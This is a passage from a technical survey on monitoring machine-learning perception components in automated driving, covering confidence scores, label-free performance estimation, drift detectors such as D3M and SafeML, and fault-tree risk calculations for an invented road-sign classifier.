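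CANARY ranked errors at least as well as the MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations by this measure and in 379 by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002. It had the best result of 20 methods in 308 combinations. The nearest competitor was best in 35, and its largest AUROC loss against the MSP was 0.039. An engineer could therefore add CANARY with little risk of making the ranking worse. It takes about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

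The gains were largest for the networks whose MSP was worst at ranking errors on ordinary images. The table gives the averages over the 77 conditions for three of the five networks. AUGRC is the accepted-error rate averaged over all thresholds.

| Network | AUROC of the MSP on ordinary images | AUROC under shift, MSP | AUROC under shift, CANARY | AUGRC under shift, MSP | AUGRC under shift, CANARY |
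|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 9.82% | 9.80% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 9.61% | 9.51% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 15.53% | 15.33% |

For ViT-B/16, a typical threshold would let through about 980 errors per 10,000 shifted images with CANARY and 982 without it. Measured by excess AURC, CANARY closed 0.7% of the gap to a perfect ranking for ViT-B/16 and 11% for EfficientNet-B4. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. With CANARY, AUROC rose by 0.0042 for the version whose MSP ranked errors less well and by 0.0008 for the other, so the gain from CANARY seems to depend on the quality of the MSP rather than the type of network.

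The count of 382 out of 385 makes the result look stronger than these figures do. A tie counts as a success, and most conditions use the same photographs with different kinds and amounts of damage, so they are far from 385 independent tests. The result also carried over, less consistently, to corrupted CIFAR-100 images. One network did at least as well with CANARY in all 75 conditions, and a second did so in 61 and was worse by no more than 0.0004 in the rest. A competing method had a higher average on both networks.

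Shin and Kim concede that CANARY cannot detect a confident error when the shifted input is typical of a wrong class in every feature direction, because neither the MSP nor the distance is then unusual. They think such inputs make up only part of the hard natural shifts, since CANARY still improved results somewhat on hard-to-classify photographs. For ViT-B/16, however, the AUROC on those photographs rose only from 0.684 to 0.687. CANARY would also accept the city's new sign if its features lie among those of real "no entry" signs.

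### When the features change under the classifier

A component can change even when its inputs stay the same. Many systems use a large pre-trained network to compute features and a small classifier to make the decision from them. If someone updates the network but keeps the same classifier, the classifier receives features that differ from those it was trained on.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this for safety classifiers, small programs that check text for harmful content. They used a language model to convert 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into *embeddings*, vectors of 896 or 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, on 7,000 of these embeddings. To imitate an update, they added a disturbance of size σ to the embeddings of the 2,000 test comments, rescaled them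 to length 1 and ran the old classifier on the results.

Without any disturbance, the classifier separated toxic from harmless comments with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. AUROC here is the chance that a toxic comment scores as more toxic than a harmless one, so it measures performance on the main task, not confidence. Disturbances with σ below 0.01 did little damage. At σ = 0.028, AUROC fell to 0.4975, about the same as guessing, and accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

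Sahoo and colleagues report a *silent failure rate* of 72%, meaning that the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. They also report that 38.4% of all test comments received a wrong label with a confidence above 0.8. At an accuracy of 51.7%, that would be 79% of the errors, so one of the figures must be slightly off. The 38.4% matters more for a risk model because it is the accepted-error rate at a threshold of 0.8. The ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, and outputs with a stated confidence of 90% were right 56% of the time.

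Confidence stays high under disturbance because of how logistic regression computes it. The classifier adds up the weighted embedding values, outputs "toxic" if the sum is positive, and becomes more confident as the sum moves away from zero in either direction. If a comment has a sum of 2, the classifier outputs "toxic" with a confidence of 0.88. If a disturbance adds −5, the sum becomes −3, and the classifier outputs "harmless" with a confidence of 0.95. Random disturbances often change the sign of the sum, but they don't tend to bring it close to zero.

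The disturbance is larger than the paper's summary suggests. Sahoo and colleagues equate a σ of 0.02 with turning the embedding by about 1 degree, which would be correct if the disturbance were a single vector of length 0.02. But they add independent noise of that size to each of 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.6 and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also state that simulated drift may not resemble a real update, and they list the size of real drift as an open question. The study therefore demonstrates that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but not how often a real update causes this.

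The paper's other claim, that instruction tuning makes such classifiers more fragile, rests on a comparison between a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and a tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference in size could also explain the result. The recommendation to retrain the small classifier after every update of the large model holds under either explanation, and it applies equally to a road-sign classifier that uses someone else's pre-trained network.

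### Objects that a detector misses

An object detector has to find the objects in an image before it can classify them, so it can make errors that have no confidence score, unlike a confident error on a sign. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the system keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines a false negative as a real object that matches none of the predicted boxes. According to that paper, developers commonly choose the threshold that gives the best compromise between the share of boxes that are right and the share of objects that the detector finds.

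The threshold has a different effect in the detector than in the sign classifier. When the car rejects a sign reading, it has still detected a sign and can turn to a map or to the driver. When the detector discards a box with a low score, the rest of the car has the same information as on an empty road. Suppose there are 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 950 have a box above the threshold, 30 have a box below it and 20 have no box. The detector misses 5% of them. Lowering the threshold can recover the 30 but also causes more false alarms, and no threshold recovers the other 20. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, also notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, so confidence alone cannot reveal it.

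*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car that approaches another one standing in its lane. A tracking program keeps a record of objects that the detector has found, but drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Misses tend to cluster here too, because a detector that misses the car for its unusual shape or load will probably miss it in the next image as well. If the detector has missed the car from the start, the tracking program has no record of it.

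Monitors can instead score the whole image, using the detector's internal activity to estimate whether it has missed something. For training, *LFA* (2026) labels an image as an error if at least one real object has no matching box, where a match requires the same class and an overlap of at least 50%. Earlier monitors learned from the detector's average precision over all classes, which can hide a single missed object. An image-level score can flag images containing some of the 20 pedestrians without a box. Developers need labelled examples of missed objects to train the monitor, and it may not work for objects that the detector misses for a new reason.

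### Whether better scores can close the gap

The MSP is arguably a crude score, and better ones might remove most confident errors. Gogulapati's certified rule accepted a quarter of all errors, so there is room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot found that scores using more of the network's features improve the ranking, as does averaging several models. ACET and CANARY each close part of the gap.

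A better confidence score does not help where the model has lost the information that distinguishes two images, because every score computed from a network's features gives the same value to images with the same features. Suppose that 300 real "no entry" signs and 200 of 10,000 new signs have the same features. Any such score must accept all 500 or reject all 500. Once people have labelled some of the new signs, developers can teach the system to reject the group, but it will also reject the 300 signs it reads correctly. Before that labelling, every labelled image with these features is a "no entry" sign, so a better score would give the group at least as high a confidence as the maximum softmax probability does.

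The same reasoning applies to a change in the law, which changes the right answer without changing the image. Systematic labelling mistakes are even worse, because developers tune and test any new score on labels with the same mistakes. When a detector produces no box for a pedestrian, there is no output to score.

Checks that use outside information are more promising for these cases. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to predict when a detector misses people. It criticises earlier methods for using only signals from inside the detector, and adds knowledge from a separate foundation model. That model may recognise what the detector cannot, but it can also make the same mistakes as the detector, as members of an ensemble do with each other. Lidar, maps and people who label a sample of images depend less on what the classifier has learned.

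In the fault tree, a better score lowers only the probability that a wrong output passes the threshold. CANARY's results suggest that this probability will change little for an already strong network.

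## Judging the condition of a component from many unlabelled outputs

When the component reads the city's new sign as "no entry" with an MSP of 0.97, the output looks like any other accepted output. A decline in the component's performance may still show up in statistics over many outputs. The easiest statistic to collect is the number of abstentions.

### Counting over a window

Under normal conditions the sign classifier abstains on a share p = 0.13 of its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the number of abstentions in a window of n outputs has

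$$\text{mean} = np \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

The classifier normally abstains on 13% of inputs, so a window of 100 outputs contains 13 abstentions on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4. A window with 15 abstentions is unremarkable, since about 32% of normal windows have 15 or more. After the distribution shift, the classifier abstains on 27% of inputs. A count of 27 is more than four standard deviations above the normal mean, and only about one normal window in 7,000 has that many or more.

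An engineer could set the alarm at 20 abstentions. It would go off in about 3% of normal windows and 96% of windows after the shift. However, the alarm comes late when fog sets in during a drive. If the monitor counts abstentions over the last 100 signs, the expected count reaches 20 only at the 50th foggy sign. With an accepted-error rate of 9% in fog, the car has by then acted on four or five wrong readings.

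The average MSP works about as well here. It falls from 0.961 to 0.923 after the shift, and the average over 100 outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.008. Disagreement between two networks is a third indicator. If they normally disagree on 5% of signs, the expected number of disagreements in 100 signs is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so 12 would stand out.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of monitoring for medical models, describes the general scheme. The operator compares a statistic of the model's outputs in the current window with the same statistic from a reference period, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. The review suggests statistics such as entropy, confidence and the frequency of each output class.

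The choice of statistic determines which changes the monitor can detect. When the city's new signs make up 2% of all signs, the abstention rate falls from 13% to 12.7%. It would take about 150,000 outputs to distinguish this drop from chance, and the drop would look like an improvement. The change shows up in class frequencies after far fewer outputs. If the component labels the new signs "no entry", a class that normally makes up 3% of outputs, that share rises to 4.9%. In 1,000 outputs that means 49 instead of 30, a difference of 3.6 standard deviations.

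But a district with many one-way streets would also raise the share of "no entry" outputs, and a street where branches hide the signs could produce 27 abstentions in 100. In both cases the classifier may still read signs as well as before. An unusual count shows that something about the inputs has changed, but the engineer still has to find out whether the error rate has changed too.

### A hundred video frames

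The standard deviation of 3.4 applies to 100 independent inputs, and successive frames of one sign are not independent. Suppose each sign appears in m frames and any two frames of the same sign have a correlation of ρ in whether the classifier abstains. Then

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

A window of 100 frames might show five signs for 20 frames each. If ρ, the correlation between abstentions on frames of the same sign, is 1, the classifier abstains on all the frames of a sign or on none, so the number of abstentions is always a multiple of 20. Its standard deviation is 15, and half of all normal windows reach the alarm limit of 20. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation is 10.9, and the 100 frames carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

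Counting signs instead of frames solves most of this problem, but the car needs much longer to fill its window. Neighbouring signs are still not fully independent, because they share the same weather and light. An engineer can estimate the real spread by dividing recordings of normal drives into windows and measuring how much the count varies between them.

### Estimating accuracy from the scores

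An alarm shows only that a statistic has changed. Several methods try to go further and estimate the error rate from unlabelled outputs. All of them start from a labelled reference set, on which the developers know the true error rate.

*Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the mean MSP, which is correct if the classifier is calibrated. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes *difference of confidences* as using the change in confidence between the reference data and the new data. In the simplest form of this method, the operator estimates the new error rate by adding the fall in mean confidence to the reference error rate, which cancels any constant overconfidence.

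*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduced, replaces the mean with a count. The developers choose a threshold t so that the share of reference outputs scoring below t equals the reference error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new outputs scoring below the same t:

$$\Pr_P\bigl(s(X) < t\bigr) = \Pr_P\bigl(f(X) \ne Y\bigr) \qquad \widehat{\text{err}}_Q = \Pr_Q\bigl(s(X) < t\bigr)$$

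Here s is the score, f the classifier, P the distribution of the reference data and Q that of the new data.

For the sign classifier, 5% of the reference outputs were wrong, so t has to leave 500 of the 10,000 outputs below it. The lowest confidence band holds 400, so t lies a quarter of the way through the next band, at an MSP of about 0.73. This threshold is only for estimating accuracy, and the car keeps its abstention threshold of 0.9. Of the 500 outputs below t, about 210 are wrong and 290 are right. Another 290 wrong outputs score above t. They offset the 290 right outputs below it, so the count below t gives the correct error rate even though t separates right outputs from wrong ones badly.

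If a quarter of the second band still scores below t after the shift, about 1,000 outputs do in total. About 495 of these are right, but 1,495 wrong outputs now score above t. These two kinds of mistake no longer cancel, so the number of outputs below t is about 1,000 less than the number of wrong outputs.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Average confidence | 3.9% | 7.7% |
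| Difference of confidences | 5% | 8.8% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 5% | 10% |

All three estimates rise, so an operator would notice a deterioration. But even the best of them gives half the true error rate.

Measured errors vary widely. In tests of image classifiers under different kinds of shift, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that ATC with the MSP as its score had a mean absolute error of 2.9 percentage points in one case and 35.6 in another. In the second case, setting a separate threshold for each class lowered the error to 27.4 points, while using energy as the score raised it to 56.5. Such estimates are hard to use in a fault tree, particularly because the operator cannot tell from the unlabelled data whether the error is closer to 3 points or 35.

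The methods depend on the relation between score and correctness staying the same. According to the paper that introduced ATC, it gives useful estimates if its threshold carries over to the new data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) names covariate shift as the condition for average confidence and ATC. That condition is not enough, because the fog in the earlier example of 30 and 80 signs was a covariate shift and still made the MSP overconfident.

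Average confidence also tends to be worst calibrated when the operator most needs the estimate, a weakness that Kirsch and Gal found in disagreement. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) raises the same objection to a widely used open-source method that estimates accuracy from calibrated probabilities.

### A change that no score can register

For one kind of change, the failure of these methods follows from a short proof. Let Z = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the inputs in a window. Each score depends only on its input and on the network's weights, which are fixed. Any rule based on the scores therefore amounts to a fixed function A(Z, R) that equals 1 if the monitor raises an alarm, where R stands for any random numbers the monitor draws. Now suppose that the inputs keep their distribution and only the right answers change. Z then has the same distribution before the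 change (P) and after it (Q), so

$$\Pr_Q\bigl(A(Z,R)=1\bigr) = \Pr_P\bigl(A(Z,R)=1\bigr)$$

The right side is the false alarm rate under normal conditions, so the monitor raises the alarm exactly as often after the change as before it, regardless of how the error rate changes.

For example, if signs that end a local limit make up 4% of all signs, the new national speed limit raises the classifier's error rate from 5% to about 9% on the day the law takes effect. The abstention rate, the average MSP, the disagreement between networks and the ATC estimate all stay the same. The proof also covers monitors that use the images directly instead of the scores, since A can be any function of the inputs. To detect the change, the operator needs information about the right answers, such as labelled images, an updated map or a notice from the transport ministry.

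Solozobov, an independent researcher, encountered this limit in an experiment on detecting fraud in about 590,000 payment transactions. Banks often learn that a payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when a customer complains. Solozobov simulated delays of 30 to 180 days and introduced artificial changes into the data. A combination of label-free indicators detected every case in which the distribution of inputs changed, but none in which only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. Label-free indicators cannot detect the second kind of change when the distribution of inputs stays the same. This matters in practice because fraudsters try to make their payments look ordinary.

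Even when the inputs change, unlabelled data do not generally determine the error rate. The radar paper also points out that, without further assumptions, several error rates fit the same inputs and outputs. A monitor therefore needs an assumption about which changes can occur, and D3M states its assumption explicitly.

### D3M: disagreement as an alarm

Many shifts in the input data are harmless. A car may read road signs just as well in a new landscape, and a monitor that reports every change in the images will soon annoy its operators. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to raise an alarm only if the shift harms the model's performance. It looks for other classifiers that fit the training data and measures how much they disagree with the deployed one. If they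 disagree much more on new inputs than on familiar ones, the training data may not determine the right answers for the new inputs.

D3M has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developers train a network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution for each logit instead of a single number. The network's prediction is the class with the highest average probability over these distributions.
2. **Calibrate.** The developers draw a window of m familiar images that the network did not train on. They sample 5,000 sets of alternative predictions for the window from the logit distributions, and record the largest share of images on which any set differs from the network's own predictions. They repeat this for 1,000 windows.
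3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same maximum for a window of m new, unlabelled inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is among the highest 10% of the values from the second stage.

D3M needs no labels or training data while it runs. It also saves computation by needing no extra networks, because all the alternative predictions come from a single last layer. But like any score computed from the network's features, it cannot detect a new sign that has the same features as a real "no entry" sign.

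Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised two-class version, which searches an entire family of classifiers for the one that disagrees most with the deployed classifier. If the training set is large enough, the false alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level, here 10%. They also prove that this version detects a harmful shift with high probability if the window is large enough, and the required window is smaller for worse shifts. But if the alternatives disagree with the deployed classifier at least as much on familiar data as on new data, the detection rate is at most of the order of the false alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor collects. This is less likely when the deployed classifier is more accurate.

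The proofs assume that the inputs in a window are independent and that the right answer for each input does not change, so the limit above applies to D3M too. There is also a gap in the step from disagreement to errors. The paper shows that if a shift raises the error rate and the family contains the true rule, some classifier in the family must disagree more on the new data. To prove the converse, it requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and ε is the classifier's original error rate. But no probability can change by more than the total variation distance, so the rise is at most κ and the condition cannot hold for any real shift. The theory therefore does not establish that an alarm means more errors.

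The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm on three datasets where the model is known to do worse than on its original data. CIFAR-10.1 is a second set of photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the tissue images come from a hospital that supplied no training data.

| Inputs per window | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
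| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue images | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 or more inputs, D3M detects these shifts reliably. With fewer, its results vary a great deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the heart records at 50 inputs. On CIFAR-10.1 with 50 inputs, a standard statistical test on an ensemble's entropies reached 68%, and Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data at run time, reached 83%.

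These figures include only runs in which the false alarm rate on familiar data stayed below 10%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training with new random starts until they had ten such runs, but do not state how many they discarded. They also chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate. A team training one network for one car would have to check the false alarm rate on its own held-out images, as the paper recommends, and might have to retrain the network.

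The most realistic test was to predict death within 14 days from the hospital records of more than 200,000 patients. A model trained on older records lost little or no accuracy in the following half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

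### SafeML and the states of a platoon

SafeML leaves the classifier's confidence out of the calculation and compares the inputs with the training data. It uses statistical distances between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance. For a single quantity, such as the brightness of pixels, this is the area between two cumulative curves:

$$W(P,Q) = \int \bigl|F_P(u) - F_Q(u)\bigr|\,du$$

F_P(u) is the share of values in P that are at most u. If every pixel is 0.1 darker than in the training images, the distance is 0.1. To judge whether a distance is unusual, SafeML draws many samples from the training data and calculates the share that are at least as far from the training data as the new input is. A very small share, called the p-value, suggests that the input comes from a different distribution.

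*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a Bayesian network for a platoon, a row of automated vehicles that follow a leader at a short distance. A neural network reads traffic signs. SafeML compares the pixels of each sign image with training images of the *predicted* class, separately for red, green and blue. The Bayesian network combines the resulting flag with the car's speed, the distance between vehicles and the quality of the sensors to calculate the probabilities of six system states. The table gives these probabilities for a car driving below the speed limit it has read.

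| State | Meaning | No SafeML flag | SafeML flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Fully safe | 42% | 2% |
| S1 | Safe with uncertainty | 14% | 3% |
| S2 | Warning | 12% | 6% |
| S3 | Elevated risk | 15% | 13% |
| S4 | High risk | 13% | 22% |
| S5 | Critical failure of the learned component | 4% | 54% |

In state S5, the vehicles fall back on ordinary adaptive cruise control, which needs no sign readings. This is close to what a multi-state risk model requires, because the failure of the learned component has its own state and a defined response. Without SafeML, a car that misreads a speed limit and exceeds the true one still has "fully safe" as its most probable state.

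There is little evidence that the flag is reliable. The detailed test covers two misclassified images, a 70 sign read as 60 and an 80 sign read as 120. SafeML flagged both, with p-values of practically zero in all three colours. With only two trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. A second table lists ten cases. SafeML flagged all six misread signs, but also two of the four signs the network read correctly, and these two cases differ only in the car's speed. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe. They mention occasional misses but report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

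The rule for raising the flag is also unclear. Under the formula, SafeML flags an image if the p-value is 0.01 or less in at least one colour. The text first gives the rule as all three colours deviating, and later as only one. The formula gives a false alarm rate of 1% to 3% on normal images, depending on how closely the colours vary together, while requiring all three to deviate gives at most 1%.

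An analyst needs measured values of these rates to tell whether the 54% is realistic. Suppose 5% of sign readings are wrong and SafeML flags 80% of them. If it also flags 3% of correct readings, a flagged reading has a 58% probability of being wrong. If it flags 20% of correct readings, the probability is 17%.

Comparing the colours of pixels also ignores their arrangement. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 have the same red ring, white disc and black strokes in similar proportions. An 80 sign misread as 30 in good light would therefore have nearly the same distribution of pixel values as the training images for 30, and SafeML would probably accept it. One of the two flagged images was dark and low in contrast, which this comparison detects well.

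### States learned from damaged images and weather

Darkness and haze can define a degraded state directly if the developers measure how much they harm the classifier. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a speed-sign classifier with an accuracy of 98% on clean images. They took 4,110 test images and added five levels of artificial haze and five levels of blur in every combination, which gave 25 versions of the whole set. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and assigned it to one of three states:

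| Accuracy on the version | Vehicle's response | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Normal operation | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limited top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

Finally, they trained a second neural network to recognise the state from a single image. It chose the right state for 92% of its test images, compared with 60% for always choosing "normal operation".

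Each state, like each region of an uncertainty wrapper, describes a condition with a measured error rate. The cut-offs are only illustrative, since a classifier that misreads nearly 30% of signs would still count as normal.

The 92% is probably optimistic. Vardal and colleagues mixed the damaged images before dividing them into training and test sets, so the training set contained other versions of most test signs. The test also included only the two kinds of damage that the monitor was trained on, at the same levels. Real rain or a cracked lens may look different, and a new type of sign in clear weather would count as normal operation. Vardal and colleagues plan to test more realistic damage and suggest waiting for several high-risk images before warning the driver. Waiting helps against isolated mistakes, but less when the monitor makes the same mistake on every frame of a sign.

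The fuzzy monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns rules from the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image. Training on about 6,100 street scenes produced ten groups of conditions, and the rules mark two of them as unreliable for an object detector. One is dark, low-contrast images from city streets on clear nights. An engineer can read these rules and exclude the two groups from the conditions in which the car may drive itself. This is harder to do with the second neural network of Vardal and colleagues.

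It performed poorly as a run-time monitor. The paper compares several monitors on scenes outside the two excluded groups, and the table gives the share of all images in each case.

| Monitor | Missed object, alarm | Missed object, no alarm | No missed object, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

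The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm on about 4% of the images in which the detector had missed an object and on about 2.5% of the others. It rarely disturbs the driver because it rarely raises an alarm, even when the detector has missed an object. The first two columns should add up to the same share for every monitor, but the sums in the paper's full comparison range from 40% to 47%, so the figures are not exact.

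The paper attributes the small gain in safety to the car already avoiding the conditions in which the detector is unreliable. But the detector still missed objects in about 40% of the remaining images, so a good monitor could have caught many more misses. In a separate test on misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, the fuzzy monitor caught none of about eleven. The abstract nevertheless claims a greater increase in safety than other monitors achieved.

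## Confidence-defined states in a fault tree calculation

An analyst can enter any states in a fault tree, including badly defined ones. How much a bad definition distorts the result depends on the rest of the tree, especially on what protects the car after a wrong reading.

### A tree with two routes to harm

For the invented sign classifier, harm can follow in two ways. In the first, the car accepts a wrong reading, and a second barrier, such as an emergency brake, fails with probability 0.01. In the second, the car rejects the reading, and the fallback (a map or the driver) fails with probability 0.001. Each route is an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the two. The car cannot both accept and reject the same reading, so the OR rule reduces to addition:

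$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = e \cdot 0.01 + r \cdot 0.001$$

Here e is the accepted-error rate and r is the share of rejected readings. Under normal conditions this gives 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.001 = 0.00023, or 2.3 in 10,000 signs. Without a threshold, the car would accept all the errors and the risk would be 5 in 10,000, so abstention more than halves it.

Rejecting a reading lowers the risk only if the probability that the reading is wrong, multiplied by 0.01, is greater than 0.001, so that probability must exceed 10%. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.1, and for a calibrated classifier it gives the confidence threshold of 0.9 that the car uses.

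Suppose the distribution shift from the earlier example occurs. In a tree with only the states "accepted" and "rejected", the analyst updates the coverage to 73% but keeps the old selective risk of 1.15%.

| Calculation | Harm from accepted readings | Harm from rejected readings | Total per 10,000 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| After the shift, old selective risk | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
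| After the shift, true accepted errors | 9.0 | 2.7 | 11.7 |

The risk has risen fivefold, but the two-state tree puts the increase at about one half. Accepted errors cause 77% of the true risk, whereas the two-state tree attributes 76% of the risk to rejected readings, which makes the fallback seem the part to improve. Halving the fallback's failure probability would lower the true risk only from 11.7 to about 10.4 in 10,000, while halving the barrier's would lower it to 7.2.

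### Which condition each mistake breaks

Keeping the old selective risk violates the stability condition. Treating "accepted" as "nominal", with a failure probability of zero, violates exhaustiveness. The tree then contains only the rejected route and gives a probability of 1.3 in 10,000 under normal conditions and 2.7 in 10,000 after the shift.

Accepted readings can also be wrong more often than rejected ones in part of the data. In the earlier table of day and night driving, 13.3% of the readings accepted at night were wrong, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The threshold raises the night risk from 10 in 10,000 to 11, with 4 from accepted errors and 7 from rejections. Night driving supplies a tenth of the signs and nearly half of the total risk of 2.3 in 10,000, but the overall figure does not show this.

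An analyst can also violate the readability condition by adding a state for accepted errors and assuming that the car slows down whenever that state occurs. Nothing on board can trigger the response, so the calculation includes a protection that does not exist.

### A state for accepted errors

The repair is to give the classifier three states: accepted and right, accepted and wrong, and rejected. "Accepted and wrong" needs its own failure rate, which varies with the operating condition c:

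$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \sum_c \Pr(c)\,\bigl[e_c\, b_c + r_c\, f_c\bigr]$$

Here b_c and f_c are the failure probabilities of the barrier and the fallback in condition c. If 90% of signs appear under normal conditions and 10% under shifted conditions, and the barrier and fallback work equally well in both, the risk is 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 11.7, or about 3.2 in 10,000.

The car cannot observe the new state, just as it cannot observe the doubt in Gansch and Adee's table, but it can observe many of the conditions through a rain sensor, a clock or its satellite position. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* that engineers usually fix all the probabilities in a fault tree at design time. With a separate rate for each condition, the car could instead recalculate the risk during a trip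 and slow down when the risk reaches 11.7 in 10,000.

This works only for conditions that can be identified without the classifier's score. A new type of sign or a change in the law can affect familiar roads in clear weather, so the errors it causes count toward the error rate for normal conditions. The only way to find them is to label some of the accepted outputs.

### How many accepted outputs to audit

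In an audit, people label a random sample of accepted outputs after the trip. The share of outputs labeled wrong estimates the selective risk, and multiplying it by coverage gives the accepted-error rate. Labels for rejected outputs are often easier to get, because a person may have to handle those cases anyway, but they can't replace this sample because they don't measure errors that passed the threshold.

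A small audit can detect a large change in selective risk. Suppose people audit 50 accepted outputs under one condition and raise an alarm if three or more are wrong. They would raise the alarm in about 2% of audits at a selective risk of 1.15%, and in about 95% at 12.3%.

Proving that a rate is very low takes far more labels. For n independent audits without a single error, the binomial bound p at 95% confidence follows from

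$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of n outputs finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim of one error in a million therefore takes about three million audited outputs with no errors. One error in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/n.

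A one-in-a-million requirement is realistic, because a car reads many signs. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a recognition error rate of 1 in 1,000 images means 0.06 failures per hour in the city, where a car meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. At one sign a minute, the invented car's rate of 2.3 harmful events per 10,000 signs works out to one every 72 hours of driving, which would be unacceptable. If the limit were one harmful event per 100 million signs and the barrier really failed only once in 100 times, the accepted-error rate could be at most one in a million.

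The size of the audit doesn't depend on the complexity of the network, which is an advantage over theory. Delseny and colleagues apply a classical bound from learning theory, which limits the gap between the error rates on the training data and in operation. For a gap of 10⁻⁵ and a complexity they consider typical of deep learning, the bound requires around 10¹⁵ training examples. An audit tests one finished classifier, and 300,000 labelled outputs without an error would support an error rate of 10⁻⁵.

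The rule holds only if the audited outputs are independent, the labels are right and the conditions stay the same. Independence is easy to violate without noticing. For the calibration data in their traffic-sign study, Groß and colleagues took 392 recorded approaches to a sign and copied each one 28 times with different simulated weather, which produced 10,976 series. If errors depended only on the weather, a set of that size without errors would support an upper bound of about 0.03% on the error rate. If they depended only on the sign, the effective sample would be 392 and the bound 0.8%, so the actual bound lies somewhere between the two.

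Labelling mistakes also limit the method. If people mislabel one image in 1,000, three million audits contain about 3,000 mistakes, some of which may hide real errors. Each operating condition also needs its own sample, so bounding the rate at 0.1% in each of 12 conditions takes 36,000 audits without an error.

### One fog bank, three failures

The barrier's failure probability of 0.01 must be the probability that it fails *when the car has accepted a wrong reading*. A test on randomly chosen signs does not measure this. Suppose a tenth of all signs appear in fog, and the barrier relies on a camera that fog also impairs.

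| | Clear (90% of signs) | Fog (10% of signs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading is wrong | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| Wrong reading passes the threshold | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Barrier fails | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| All three | 0.00001 | 0.0082 | 0.00083 |

Multiplying the first three averages gives 1.5 in 10,000. The correct figure is higher, 8.3 in 10,000, because all three probabilities rise together in fog. Calculating the risk separately for clear weather and fog, and then averaging, avoids this error.

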